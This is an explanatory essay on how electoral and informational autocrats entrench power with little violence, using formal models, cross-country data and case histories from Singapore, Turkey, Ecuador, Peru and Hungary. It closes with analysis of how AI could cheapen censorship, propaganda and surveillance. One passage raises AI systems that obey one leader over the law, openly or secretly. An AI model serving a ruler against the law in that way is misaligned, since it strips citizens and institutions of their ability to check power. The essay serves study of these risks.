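# How Rulers Entrench Power Without Mass Violence, and What Capable AI Could Change

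## What it means to entrench power without mass violence

Many authoritarian rulers of the past half-century have stayed in office for decades while holding regular elections, letting some opposition parties compete and killing few people. Lee Kuan Yew led Singapore for thirty-one years, Mahathir Mohamad led Malaysia for twenty-two, and Viktor Orbán led Hungary for sixteen years in a row. By contrast, the better-known dictators of the twentieth century, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, ruled through mass terror.

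Rulers who follow the newer pattern hold elections, which give people a regular chance to vote for someone else, and forgo terror, the most obvious way of stopping them. Yet these rulers seldom lose. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that they survive mainly by convincing most citizens that they govern well, and that open brutality would undermine that impression.

### The main terms

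*Entrenchment* means making a ruler or group hard to remove by ordinary political means, such as elections, courts or a revolt inside the ruling party. In December 2015, for example, Ecuador's legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits; the party of the president, Rafael Correa, had won 73 percent of the seats. This kind of entrenchment can still be reversed. Mass protests, defeats in local elections and a changed economy had already led Correa to announce that he would not run in 2017, as Bermeo recounts in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016). Some writers on AI set a far higher bar. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Almost all the historical evidence concerns the ordinary, reversible kind, which is easy to confuse with the extreme kind.

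*Backsliding* is the gradual weakening of democratic checks by an elected government, mostly through formally legal steps. Bermeo uses the word more broadly, to include military coups, and calls the gradual kind "executive aggrandizement". Her leading case is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Voters there approved two dozen constitutional changes in a 2010 referendum, so the government could truthfully say that the people had agreed to them. One of the changes let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court.

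In a *self-coup*, which is quicker and illegal, a sitting leader seizes powers that the constitution denies them, as Alberto Fujimori did when he closed Peru's Congress in April 1992. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups worldwide between 1950 and 2022. They are now rare in democracies, where the slow legal route has largely replaced them. Bermeo counts five in the 1990s and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Leaders who grab power also tend to do so more than once. *Incumbent takeovers*, a dataset of power grabs by sitting leaders in every type of regime, lists 495 between 1918 and 2019, by only 279 leaders.

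An *electoral autocracy* holds multiparty elections on terms so unequal that the incumbent rarely loses. Singapore is a long-standing example. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 57 such countries at the end of 2025, with 46 percent of the world's population, in *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey. Thirteen countries on the democratic side and eight on the autocratic side are so close to the line that measurement error could move them across it. Incumbents in electoral autocracies do sometimes lose, as in Hungary, which was on the list a few months before its voters removed Orbán (Bluewin, *Magyar's party wins two-thirds majority*, 2026).

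Guriev and Treisman use the term "informational autocracy" for rule that relies mainly on persuading citizens that the leader is competent, and only a little on fear. They see Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore as the pioneer. Their later book, *Spin Dictators*, calls such rulers "spin" dictators and contrasts them with "fear" dictators such as Kim Jong-un. A country can be both an informational autocracy and an "electoral autocracy", because the first term describes how the leader rules and the second describes the terms on which elections are contested.

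Their theory centres on an *informed elite*, the minority of citizens who can see how well the ruler governs and could tell the rest. A ruler can censor these people or co-opt them. *Co-optation* means using money, office or favours to buy the support or silence of people who could cause trouble. For example, Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage.

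### Four methods and the dangers they remove

Each of Correa's three elected predecessors in Ecuador lost office early. Bermeo attributes this to fierce press criticism, street protests and the decisions of legislators and judges. Those threats and losing an election are nearly all that a ruler of this kind has to fear. The four classic methods match these threats fairly well.

Censorship protects rulers from an informed public, and it is their most common tactic. Nord and colleagues find that governments are increasing media censorship in 32 of the 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Governments seldom impose a blackout, because they can censor through legal and economic pressure. Correa's government made journalists legally liable for information that was not true, verified, timely and put in context, a standard that almost any awkward story can fail. In Turkey, many media outlets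 belong to holding companies that depend on government contracts, and more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013.

Governments can manage elections to stop an opponent who might win. Stuffing ballot boxes is a crude method that foreign monitors have become good at catching, and a diplomat whom Bermeo quotes remarks that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day". More skilled governments begin months or years earlier, so they can win even if the votes are counted honestly. They keep strong candidates off the ballot, pack the electoral commission, give the opposition little airtime, spend public money on their own campaigns and rewrite the rules for allocating seats.

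A ruler's most dangerous rival often sits in the same government. Such a rival could lawfully use the legislature or the courts against the ruler, through an impeachment, a vote of no confidence or an unwelcome ruling, so a ruler who has pliant legislators and judges has closed those routes. In Senegal, President Abdoulaye Wade used both approaches between 2006 and 2008. He had the legislature's procedures rewritten to weaken a politician who might have challenged him, and he set up a second chamber in which most members owed their seats to him. In Turkey, a 2014 law gave the justice minister direct power over appointments to the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had been removed. A parliament also gives a ruler seats and salaries to hand out, which may partly explain why autocrats keep parliaments they could do without. In 1975, almost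 half of all non-democracies had no elected legislature. By 2015, Guriev and Treisman report, more than two-thirds had one in which other parties held at least a token number of seats.

Controlling information protects a ruler from coordinated protest, and censorship is only one way to do it. Joining a small demonstration is much riskier than joining a huge one, so people who would gladly march stay at home unless they expect others to turn up. A ruler therefore gains a good deal by keeping angry people from finding one another, even if they stay angry. Turkish laws let the authorities block websites and identify internet users. In Ecuador, the state could dissolve any citizens' organisation that it judged disruptive of the public peace. Propaganda also helps, because steady praise for the leader makes each critic feel alone.

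Real regimes mix these methods, and the methods overlap. A court that disqualifies a candidate is also managing an election, and censorship stops newspapers from announcing protest marches. Pairing methods with dangers is therefore a simplification, but it lets us judge any new tool by which of the four dangers it would reduce, and for whom.

### Why every ruler needs other people

All four methods involve *dependence on cooperation*, meaning that the ruler needs other people to do the work, and any of them may refuse, delay or leak. Somebody has to read the newspapers, draft the slanted law, sign the disqualification and guard the square.

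Stead and Hobbs describe rulers' dependence on other people at two levels. Heads of state have needed a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might challenge them. Ordinary people have also had some power over their rulers, because the state needed them to work, serve in the army and help govern. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration*, and whoever runs a project that large has to persuade the workforce that its aim is good, or at least acceptable.

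President Ferdinand Marcos lost power in the Philippines after persuasion failed. When troops shot dead the opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983, Marcos could not convincingly deny complicity, and the protest movement that followed eventually split the army.

But cooperation is easier to keep than that story suggests. Guriev and Treisman cite a count of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's violent response to unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. Members of the security forces defected in only 17 percent of them. Rulers also pay the people they need most, watch them, and choose methods that require little of anyone. A tax inspector who will audit a newspaper is surely easier to find than a soldier who will fire on a crowd, and that alone is a reason to prefer the quieter methods. So dependence on cooperation has limited every ruler so far, but only in a fairly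 modest sense. There has always been some order that too few people would carry out, and no ruler has had another way to get it done.

### Low violence is not the absence of coercion

To select informational autocrats for a comparison of leaders' speeches, Guriev and Treisman looked for rulers under whom the state committed fewer than five political killings a year and held no more than 100 political prisoners at the peak. These limits are low, but they still allow some killing and imprisonment, and they leave out most of what such governments do to people.

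Common methods include detentions of a few hours or days, house arrest, tax raids, dismissal from a job, and refusal of housing, a university place or a passport. Prosecutors also bring charges that appear unrelated to politics. Guriev and Treisman's examples include corruption, adultery, disrupting traffic, stealing street art and illegal elk hunting. Lee Kuan Yew scolded Mahathir for arresting the opposition leader Anwar Ibrahim under the Internal Security Act in 1998, when an ordinary criminal charge would have looked better. When an aide proposed death threats against a television magnate, Montesinos instead stripped the man of his Peruvian citizenship, so that the rules against foreign ownership of the media barred him from owning his station.

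These measures are all deniable. The victim and the victim's colleagues know what has happened, but the wider public sees only something like a tax case.

"Without mass violence" describes only how a regime is behaving now, and a government with a mild record can still become harsher. Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after the coup attempt of 2016, and Nord and colleagues find that the use of torture against political opponents grew substantially worse in 33 countries over the decade to 2025. Quiet methods may work partly because people know the government could use harsher ones.

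### Telling legitimate power from illegitimate power

Staying in office for a long time is not in itself an abuse of power. Popular governments repeatedly win elections, pass laws their opponents hate and appoint judges they like. Whether their power is legitimate depends on process, accountability and openness. Process means that they gained power under rules that already existed and applied to everyone. Accountability means that voters, courts, legislators and the press can still check them and eventually replace them. Openness means that they act in public and give their real reasons.

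Montesinos's bribes clearly fail on openness, and Fujimori's closure of Congress clearly fails on process. The Turkish referendum of 2010 seems acceptable on process but poor on accountability, because it let the president appoint most members of a court that is supposed to restrain presidents.

Popular leaders with large majorities are much harder cases to judge. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters endorsed Correa's plan for an assembly to write a new constitution, 64 percent then approved the constitution it wrote, and poverty and inequality fell by unprecedented amounts. Bermeo points out that established democracies change their election and media laws all the time, so bad intent is hard to prove, and that the institutions under attack are sometimes already corrupt.

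The same difficulty now arises in Hungary with Orbán's opponent in power. Péter Magyar's two-thirds majority lets him amend the constitution and replace Orbán's appointees, and *Ungarn* (Heitzer, 2026) describes him as taking Orbán's system apart with its own weapons. Anyone who objected to these methods when Orbán used them has to explain what is different now. The best answer is probably accountability, meaning that the next majority can undo what this one has done, but only time will show whether it can.

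### Where AI comes in

A *large language model* is an AI system, trained on very large amounts of text, that answers questions and writes. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models. An *AI agent* uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

The four methods all take labour. Much of it is reading, sorting, drafting, watching and persuading, and software can now do some of each. 80,000 Hours argues that small groups with AI workforces could carry out large undertakings without the human teams they once had to win over. Some writers also worry about systems that obey one leader over the law, openly or in secret. 80,000 Hours also lists forces that could counter this. Competition between companies could put equally strong systems in many hands, and AI could make government more transparent or help citizens pool their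 preferences. No state yet runs mainly on AI labour, so part of the argument relies on inference from rulers who still needed people.

Several kinds of evidence can help answer whether control of capable AI makes the old methods of entrenchment easier to use, adds new ones, or weakens the old ones. Formal models can show which of a ruler's burdens matter most and what should follow if one of them is reduced. Cross-country data can show how common and how durable these regimes are, and case records can show the order of events and what finally went wrong for the ruler. Experiments can measure how censorship and persuasion affect people's beliefs and actions. Tests of AI systems can show which requests current systems carry out or refuse, and observing governments can show how officials actually use the technology.

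## Formal models of how rulers survive through information and bargains

A formal model reduces a political situation to a few players, what each wants and knows, and the choices open to them. The modeller then looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. These models express a ruler's burdens as quantities, such as the cost of silencing a newspaper. None of the models below includes AI, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from their quantities, not a result the modellers proved.

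### How an incompetent leader can pass for an unlucky one

In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) begin with a leader who is either competent or incompetent. The economy can have a good or bad year under either kind of leader, but good years are more likely under a competent one. The leader and the informed elite know how competent the leader is and how the economy really did, but other citizens know neither.

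The leader then spends some of the country's output on living standards, meaning private incomes and public services, and can spend the rest on propaganda, censorship, and rewards for members of the elite who keep quiet. Each group within the elite either takes the reward or tells the public what it knows.

Citizens see three signals: their own living standards, whether the government's claims of competence are convincing, and whether any criticism from the elite reaches them. They do not see total output or how much the leader spends on manipulation. They use the signals to work out how likely the leader is to be competent, and revolt if a replacement of average quality would be enough of an improvement to make revolting worthwhile.

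A competent leader in this model spends nothing on manipulation because he can demonstrate his ability without it, and Guriev and Treisman assume that the elite cannot convincingly call him incompetent. An incompetent leader cannot survive a bad year. Output is already low, and diverting any of it to propaganda would push living standards below anything a competent leader would deliver.

An incompetent leader who has a good year can survive by giving citizens the living standards of a bad year and spending the difference on manipulation. Citizens then see low living standards, a convincing official excuse and no criticism, which is what they would see under a competent leader in a bad year.

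This also explains why citizens listen to propaganda from a government that has a strong incentive to lie. Incompetent leaders have to pay to make their claims convincing, and sometimes they fail. A convincing claim is therefore weak evidence of competence, and citizens are right to give it some weight.

A leader who gets away with this for several years can even build a good reputation, because citizens count each year of survival as evidence. This happens only if an incompetent leader does not have a good year and fool the public more often than a competent leader has a bad year. Otherwise, citizens know that survival proves little, and they lower their opinion of the leader every year until they revolt.

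### Why propaganda makes the other tools more valuable

In the model, as long as living standards stay acceptable to citizens, an incompetent leader's chance of survival is the chance that no criticism reaches them multiplied by the chance that the propaganda convinces them.

Censorship and co-optation both raise the chance that no criticism gets through, so they are *substitutes*, meaning more of one makes the other less useful. If every newspaper owner has taken money to stay quiet, the censor has nothing left to block.

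Propaganda is a *complement* to both, meaning that it makes each more useful and each makes it more useful. Suppose a leader needs silence and convincing propaganda to survive, and the propaganda convinces people half the time. Raising the chance of silence from 40 to 60 percent then raises the leader's chance of survival from 20 to 30 percent. If the propaganda always convinces people, the same increase in silence raises the chance of survival from 40 to 60 percent, twice the gain.

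Because censorship and co-optation serve the same purpose, the ruler relies on one of them, and the choice can depend on what members of the elite expect of each other. If a few groups refuse the ruler's money, the ruler can spend it on propaganda. That makes it more important for the remaining groups to speak out, so they may refuse as well. Guriev and Treisman suggest that this could explain why similar dictatorships behave differently. When they wrote, Iran had the world's strictest limits on internet content, while Morocco's monarchy preferred patronage and had few such limits. When both arrangements are possible, co-optation gives the ruler better odds of staying in power, but a ruler stuck with censorship cannot switch alone, because the elite would refuse any payment the ruler would find worth making.

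The result that bribery and censorship are substitutes depends on assuming that all members of the elite are alike. If some have stronger scruples than others, the cheapest plan may be to bribe the less scrupulous members and censor the rest, in which case each tool makes the other more valuable.

In an extension of the model, the leader can also spend money on police to make revolt harder. Within an arrangement that already works, the leader always gets more from the information tools than from police, so force remains a last resort. This result depends on Guriev and Treisman's assumption that force is expensive. They write that a leader who could afford enough police to make revolt pointless would always pay for them and never use the other tools. This assumption matters for AI because a large fall in the cost of policing could bring back rule by fear.

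Gitmez and Sonin (2023) find that propaganda and violence reinforce each other, disputing the idea that propaganda replaces violence. Propaganda works better on people who face harsher punishment for opposition, and once a regime has removed its most sceptical citizens, it can influence the rest more heavily.

### Why a large economic shock breaks the arrangement

A downturn directly hurts an incompetent leader, who pays for manipulation out of the surplus from a good year. Without that surplus, the leader can't fund bribes or convincing excuses when citizens have the most reason to doubt the leader.

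The gap between good and bad years also affects whether citizens believe favourable messages. If the gap is small, even a lucky incompetent leader has little to spend on deceiving people, so favourable messages are probably true. A somewhat wider gap helps the leader by providing more money for deception. But if the gap is very wide, citizens who hear only good news realise that a lucky incompetent leader could have paid for all of it, so they stop believing it and revolt. Guriev and Treisman point out that the same could happen when people notice that comparable countries are doing much better than their own.

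In a second version of the model, output can take any value between a low and a high, so a leader can survive a mildly bad year. Rulers who rely on censorship respond to a downturn by spending a larger share of output on censorship and propaganda, while rulers who rely on co-optation do more to protect living standards. Turkey seems to fit the censorship pattern, as its growth rate fell from 7.8 percent in 2010 to 0.8 percent in 2012 and the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49.

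### An illustration: hidden censorship and heavy censorship

Citizens who hear no criticism have to judge whether there is nothing to criticise or a censor has blocked the criticism. Guriev and Treisman credit Shadmehr and Bernhardt (2015) with analysing this problem. The following example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than any published model.

Citizens initially believe that the leader is competent with probability 0.5. A competent leader attracts no damaging criticism, so citizens hear none. Criticism exposes an incompetent leader unless the censor blocks it, which happens with probability b. Citizens who hear no criticism use Bayes' rule to update their belief that the leader is competent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5b), or 1/(1+b). If they revolt when this belief is below 0.6, silence protects the leader only if b is at most 2/3.

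| True chance that the censor blocks criticism | What citizens think the chance is | Belief in competence after silence | Incompetent leader's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 90% |

In this example, censoring a larger share of criticism helps the leader up to a rate of two-thirds, even if everyone knows the rate. Above that, citizens who know the rate no longer find silence reassuring, and they revolt whether or not any criticism gets through. A leader whose censor blocks 90 percent of criticism is therefore certain to fall if citizens know the rate, but survives nine times out of ten if they think it is 50 percent.

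Citizens' mistaken beliefs about censorship can also hurt competent leaders. If the censor blocks only half of all criticism but citizens think it blocks 90 percent, they will revolt after hearing no criticism, even when the leader is competent.

The last row of the table departs from Guriev and Treisman's model in one respect, because its citizens misjudge how much the leader spends. In the model, citizens cannot see this spending, but they understand the leader's incentives and work out the likely amount, so the leader cannot fool them about it for long. The mistake is most plausible just after a change in technology, when the government knows what its new tools can do and the public does not.

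### What cheaper manipulation would do

AI could most obviously reduce the cost of propaganda and censorship. In the censorship case of Guriev and Treisman's model, the leader splits the manipulation budget equally between the two. With a budget of B, a cost of P for fully convincing propaganda and a cost of X for blocking all criticism, the leader survives a good year with probability B²/(4PX). For a fixed budget, halving either cost doubles the chance of survival and halving both quadruples it, until the leader is spending more on either tool than it can use.

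But this holds only while citizens trust the signals. Citizens find good news more believable when everyone knows that censorship is ineffective, and Guriev and Treisman find that high censorship costs make rule by manipulation easier to sustain. Cheap censorship that everyone knows about has the opposite effect. In the version of their model with many possible levels of output, a well-known fall in the cost of propaganda leads an incompetent leader to spend less on manipulation and more on living standards, because citizens are harder to reassure. AI would therefore probably help a ruler most if its use stayed hidden, so the visibility of censorship matters at least as much as its cost.

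The model also points towards less bribery and more censorship as propaganda gets cheaper. When propaganda is more convincing, criticism from the elite is the main thing left that could expose the leader. Members of the elite then have more reason to speak out, and they demand more money to stay quiet.

AI could also enlarge or shrink the informed elite, depending on who controls the systems people use. Guriev and Treisman (2020), in *A theory of informational autocracy*, find that informational autocracy replaces violent dictatorship once this elite is large enough, and gives way to democracy when there are too many informed people to bribe or censor. A chatbot that answers honestly about budgets and court rulings could turn many ordinary citizens into informed ones, while one under government control could keep them uninformed but let them think they had checked the facts.

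### How many supporters a ruler has to pay

In the models so far, the elite matters mostly because of what it could tell the public. But the people whose cooperation a ruler needs also expect something in return.

*Selectorate theory* explains how the number of people a leader depends on shapes a government. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The *selectorate* is everyone who could have a part in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smaller group whose support the leader needs to stay in office. A leader can offer supporters private rewards, which only they enjoy, or public goods such as roads and schools, which benefit everyone.

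Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend. A coalition of 100 people could receive $1 million each, which would buy a great deal of loyalty. A coalition of a million people could receive only $100 each, so the leader would do better to build something they can all use. In the theory, this is why leaders with large coalitions provide more public goods, even if they are no kinder than other leaders.

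Members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate are also more loyal, because they have far more to lose from a change of leader. A rival who takes power with a supporter's help may not need that supporter afterwards. If places in the new coalition were filled at random from a million people, each person's chance of getting one would be 1 in 10,000 with 100 places, compared with 1 in 2 with 500,000 places.

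AI could change the size of the winning coalition. If software did the work of clerks, analysts and some of the police, a ruler would need fewer people's support and could pay each of them more. The theory then implies more private rewards, fewer public goods and greater loyalty to the leader. But AI could also make some people harder to replace, such as the engineers who keep the systems running. Supporters in a small coalition are loyal because they are easy to replace, so a ruler who depended on a few such engineers might have a smaller but less secure coalition.

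Gilli and Li (2021) show that better information can make a dictator behave worse. A leader whose character is uncertain has a reason to behave well, because good behaviour improves their reputation. That reason disappears as the selectorate learns what the leader is really like. AI that made government more transparent could therefore make a dictator's choices worse, unless it also made the dictator easier to remove.

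### Legislatures as a way for allies to check the ruler

No court can make a dictator pay supporters the share they were promised, so they can rely on the promise only as far as they can enforce it themselves.

Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a ruler who promises allies a share of the benefits of governing. There are benefits to share in good times but none in a crisis. Only the ruler knows which it is, so a ruler who wants to cheat can claim that the money has run out. Boix and Svolik argue that this problem is why many dictators have legislatures, ruling councils and party committees.

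The allies can punish the ruler only by rebelling, which is a crude tool. A rebellion succeeds only if enough of them join, and those who join a failed one suffer for it. Each ally must also estimate how much a challenger would offer without knowing the others' estimates. Worst of all, the allies may rebel against a ruler who was telling the truth about the crisis.

Regular meetings under known rules reduce this danger. Allies who sit in a legislature or on a ruling council see more of what the government is doing, and they notice when the ruler breaks the rules. The ruler gains too, because honest rulers face fewer unnecessary coups. Power-sharing can then survive bad times that would otherwise have ended it.

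All of this depends on a credible threat of rebellion. Boix and Svolik describe the balance of power with two numbers, the share of power that the ruler controls personally and the share that anyone needs to govern. Suppose that governing takes 60 percent. A ruler with 30 percent needs allies who hold another 30 percent. The other notables together hold 70 percent, so their threat is credible because they could govern without the ruler. If the ruler's own share rises to 45 percent, the others hold only 55 percent and can no longer govern alone. The ruler still needs allies until reaching 60 percent, but they can no longer enforce the bargain.

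These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI could matter well before a ruler could do without people. Its effect would depend on how much it changed the share of power under the ruler's personal control. If a president's office ran the surveillance and administrative systems directly, that share would rise, and Boix and Svolik predict that rulers abandon institutions when power shifts sharply in their favour. The balance might not change at all if separate ministries, regions or companies ran the systems. AI could also help the ruler's allies, for example by checking the government's accounts for missing money, though a ruler could use similar tools to discover a plot before it had enough members to succeed.

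Meng, in *Accessing the State*, doubts that meetings and rules are enough to restrain a leader. Her model implies that institutions do so only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers and limits the leader's use of power and resources. By that reasoning, a defence minister who controls the army is a better safeguard than a well-informed but powerless legislature. In a government that relied on AI, the equivalent would probably be a minister who could switch off an important system or refuse access to it.

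### The dictator's dilemma

In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, who had ruled Romania for more than two decades, spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd that party officials had gathered. He expected cheers, but the crowd jeered him, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

Ceauşescu's mistake illustrates what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the *dictator's dilemma*. People who fear a ruler hide what they think, so the more frightening the ruler is, the less the ruler knows about their discontent. Guriev and Treisman describe earlier models of a related problem, in which free media tell the ruler which bureaucrats are failing but also help the opposition to organise. A ruler who silences the press to stop the opposition therefore knows less about what is going wrong.

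*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns Wintrobe's idea into a model. A popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular ruler sometimes appears to receive it too, and this is more likely in a more repressive regime. The ruler can mobilise the security forces, which guarantees survival but has a drawback that is smaller in a more repressive regime. If the ruler does not mobilise them, an opposition that doubts the public support may mount a challenge, which succeeds only if the ruler really is unpopular.

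In a mildly repressive regime, public support is mostly genuine and the opposition believes it, so the ruler can relax. In a very repressive regime, nobody believes public displays of support, but the ruler has little to lose by mobilising the security forces and does so as a precaution. The ruler is in danger at intermediate levels of repression, where he may bet that the support is real while the opposition bets, sometimes correctly, that it is fake.

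The arithmetic is the same as in the censorship example, except that discontent is hidden by fear instead of a censor. Suppose the ruler is popular with probability 0.5, an unpopular ruler still hears cheering nine times in ten, and the opposition mounts a challenge if it thinks the chance that the ruler is popular is below 0.6. After cheering, that chance is 0.53, so the opposition mounts a challenge. A ruler who does not mobilise therefore has a 53 percent chance of survival.

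A managed election can improve those odds. Gehlbach and colleagues show that the ruler's best election is one that a popular ruler always wins and an unpopular one sometimes loses. With these numbers, an unpopular ruler should win about 74 percent of the time. A victory is then just believable enough to deter the opposition, and the ruler's overall chance of survival rises to 88 percent. Because nobody learns anything from an election the government could not have lost, a ruler has a reason to allow some opposition candidates and election monitors.

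However, the ruler in this model chooses more repression with elections than without them when building up the security forces is moderately difficult, and may choose less when it is easy.

A ruler can also limit censorship to stay informed. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2021), the government censors less so that public information can guide its decision on whether to invest in repression. Gehlbach and Luo (2022) argue that a ruler who can fine-tune punishment to produce any level of self-censorship entirely avoids the trade-off between censoring and staying informed.

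AI could improve the ruler's information. In their 2024 model, Gehlbach and colleagues assume that the ruler and the opposition are equally uncertain about the ruler's popularity. If AI surveillance let the ruler alone tell real support from fake, the ruler could mobilise the security forces only when necessary. The public would remain as uncertain as before, so the ruler would gain the benefits of an informative press without its dangers.

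This would work only if the AI had access to information that people had not already learned to hide. In a country where people are afraid, public posts will mostly contain praise, and reading more of them won't reveal what people really think. If people knew that a machine was reading their private messages, they might start censoring those too. AI is more likely to help with information that people cannot easily disguise, such as what they buy, where they go and whether satellite images match the harvest a local official reported. Censorship could also make a state's own AI worse, because it would learn from censored text.

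### What models cannot show

Guriev and Treisman admit that their model is hard to test. It allows more than one equilibrium, so a country that censors heavily and one that hardly censors can both fit it. Informational autocracies were also fairly new when they wrote, which left few completed cases to examine. Researchers can test some broader patterns statistically, such as whether dictators with legislatures last longer, but no dataset records how competent a leader really is or how much criticism the censor stopped.

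Each model also leaves out things that are essential to another. Guriev and Treisman set aside the problem of how protesters coordinate, although preventing coordination is one of the main reasons governments censor. Gehlbach and colleagues treat the opposition as a single player, so it never has to coordinate. Because of differences like these, the models reach conflicting conclusions about whether propaganda reduces or increases repression, and choosing between them requires evidence about actual regimes and citizens.

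The hardest gap to fill in applying these models to AI is measurement. The models give the direction of an effect when a cost falls, but they have no units, so we cannot use them to estimate whether halving a ministry's writing budget would matter. AI may also be reducing a different cost from the one in the models. A language model makes propaganda much cheaper to write, but the cost in Guriev and Treisman's model is that of making propaganda convincing, and a government can produce a great deal of text without convincing anyone.

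## Cross-country data on low-violence autocracies

If rulers now survive mainly through persuasion, as the informational models suggest, they should kill and jail fewer people than rulers did fifty years ago. Guriev and Treisman built a dataset to test this.

### Counting killings and prisoners

The dataset, called Authoritarian Control Techniques, covers leaders who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years in a row. Guriev and Treisman counted a country as a non-democracy if it scored below 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. This broad category includes absolute monarchs as well as elected presidents of half-free countries.

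They then estimated political killings under each leader up to 2015, using more than 950 sources such as truth commission reports and newspapers. They counted a killing if state agents killed a non-violent person for political reasons. This includes shootings of unarmed protesters and any death of a political prisoner in custody, even if officials blamed natural causes. It excludes deaths in two-sided fighting. Complete yearly counts of political prisoners did not exist, so they used the year with the highest reported number. They counted protesters as prisoners if police held them for more than a few hours.

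| Share of leaders with | Earlier starters | Leaders who started in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in the peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The decline in civil wars since the 1990s does not explain the fall. Guriev and Treisman also compare a narrower group, which excludes leaders whose rule overlapped with a civil war or major insurgency and keeps only those who left office within ten years. In this group, the share with more than ten killings a year falls even further, from 61 percent of leaders who took power in the 1970s to 17 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. In Morocco, sources report about 16 state killings a year under King Hassan and less than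 one a year under his son. There are many exceptions, including Bashar al-Assad of Syria, who averaged nearly 1,500 a year.

Human rights groups watch more closely now than they did in the 1970s, which should make recent rulers look worse, so Guriev and Treisman think violence may have fallen more than measured. But they also argue that modern autocrats hide their violence, and deaths that nobody traces to the state aren't counted, which could make the measured decline too large. I trust the decline in large-scale repression most, because a government can disguise one murder as a robbery far more easily than it can hide a thousand prisoners.

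The five-year rule excludes any ruler who tried quiet methods and fell after three years. The dataset can therefore show that long-serving autocrats became less violent, but not that being less violent helped them stay in power.

### What rulers talk about, and who believes them

Guriev and Treisman tested the prediction that an autocrat who wants to seem competent will sound more like a democratic politician than like Stalin. They counted words in speeches to the general public by eighteen leaders. Five were informational autocrats (Putin, Correa, Chávez, Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan and Lee Kuan Yew in his later years), seven were overt dictators and six were democrats. They used lists of word stems for violence, economic performance and public services, and checked the lists on texts whose content they already knew, such as prosecutors' closing arguments and International Monetary Fund briefings.

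| Average share of words about | Overt dictators | Informational autocrats | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 1.41% | 0.51% | 0.65% |
| Economic performance | 0.99% | 2.28% | 1.87% |
| Public services | 0.12% | 0.58% | 0.32% |

The informational autocrats differ clearly from the overt dictators on all three subjects, but their differences from the democrats on violence and the economy could easily be due to chance. The sample is also small and hand-picked. All five informational autocrats spoke after 1980, while four of the seven overt dictators came to power before the Second World War ended, so part of the contrast may arise because politicians everywhere now talk more about hospitals and wages.

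The evidence on citizens is much broader. The Gallup World Poll interviews around 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries, and Guriev and Treisman used its answers from 2006 to 2017. They treated people who had completed higher education as a rough stand-in for the informed elite and compared them with others in the same country and year, which removes differences between countries.

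In countries with a free press, highly educated and less educated people are equally likely to tell Gallup that their media have a lot of freedom. A gap appears as the press becomes less free, and in censored countries the less educated are up to 8 percentage points more likely to say their media are free. In solid democracies, the highly educated approve of the national leadership more than others do, while in autocracies they approve of it less. The highly educated in autocracies also report higher life satisfaction than everyone else, so neither general unhappiness nor income explains their lower approval.

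The gap in approval fits a theory in which educated people see through the ruler and the rest do not. But it would also appear if less educated people were more afraid to criticise the government to an interviewer, even if nobody had been fooled. The gap also exists in flawed democracies. The most important test of the theory is whether the gap is smaller under rulers who rely on fear, but nobody can check this with these data because Gallup has no polls from North Korea or Syria and only one from Cuba.

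### Do legislatures and elections prolong autocratic rule?

Autocrats have widely adopted democratic institutions. Of the dictators who started in the 1970s, 14 percent first came to office through an election, compared with 56 percent of those who started in the 2000s. International observers monitored 26 percent of elections in non-democracies in the late 1980s and 84 percent by 2012. Over roughly the same period, allegations of media bias and harassment of opposition candidates became more common, which is consistent with rulers moving their cheating to the months before election day.

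Several statistical studies test whether such institutions keep rulers in office. In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), Gandhi and Przeworski examined the authoritarian rulers who held power between 1946 and 1996 and concluded that legislatures with parties lengthen a ruler's tenure by giving possible opponents a stake in it. Boix and Svolik also found historical support for their model's prediction that dictators last longer when they share power through institutions.

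Elections have a more mixed effect on regime survival. In *Autocratic Elections* (2017), Knutsen, Nygård and Wig studied 259 autocracies between 1946 and 2008 and found that an election raises the risk that the regime will collapse soon afterwards. This is probably because an election gives opponents a date on which to act together. They also found weaker evidence that holding elections makes a regime more stable in the longer run.

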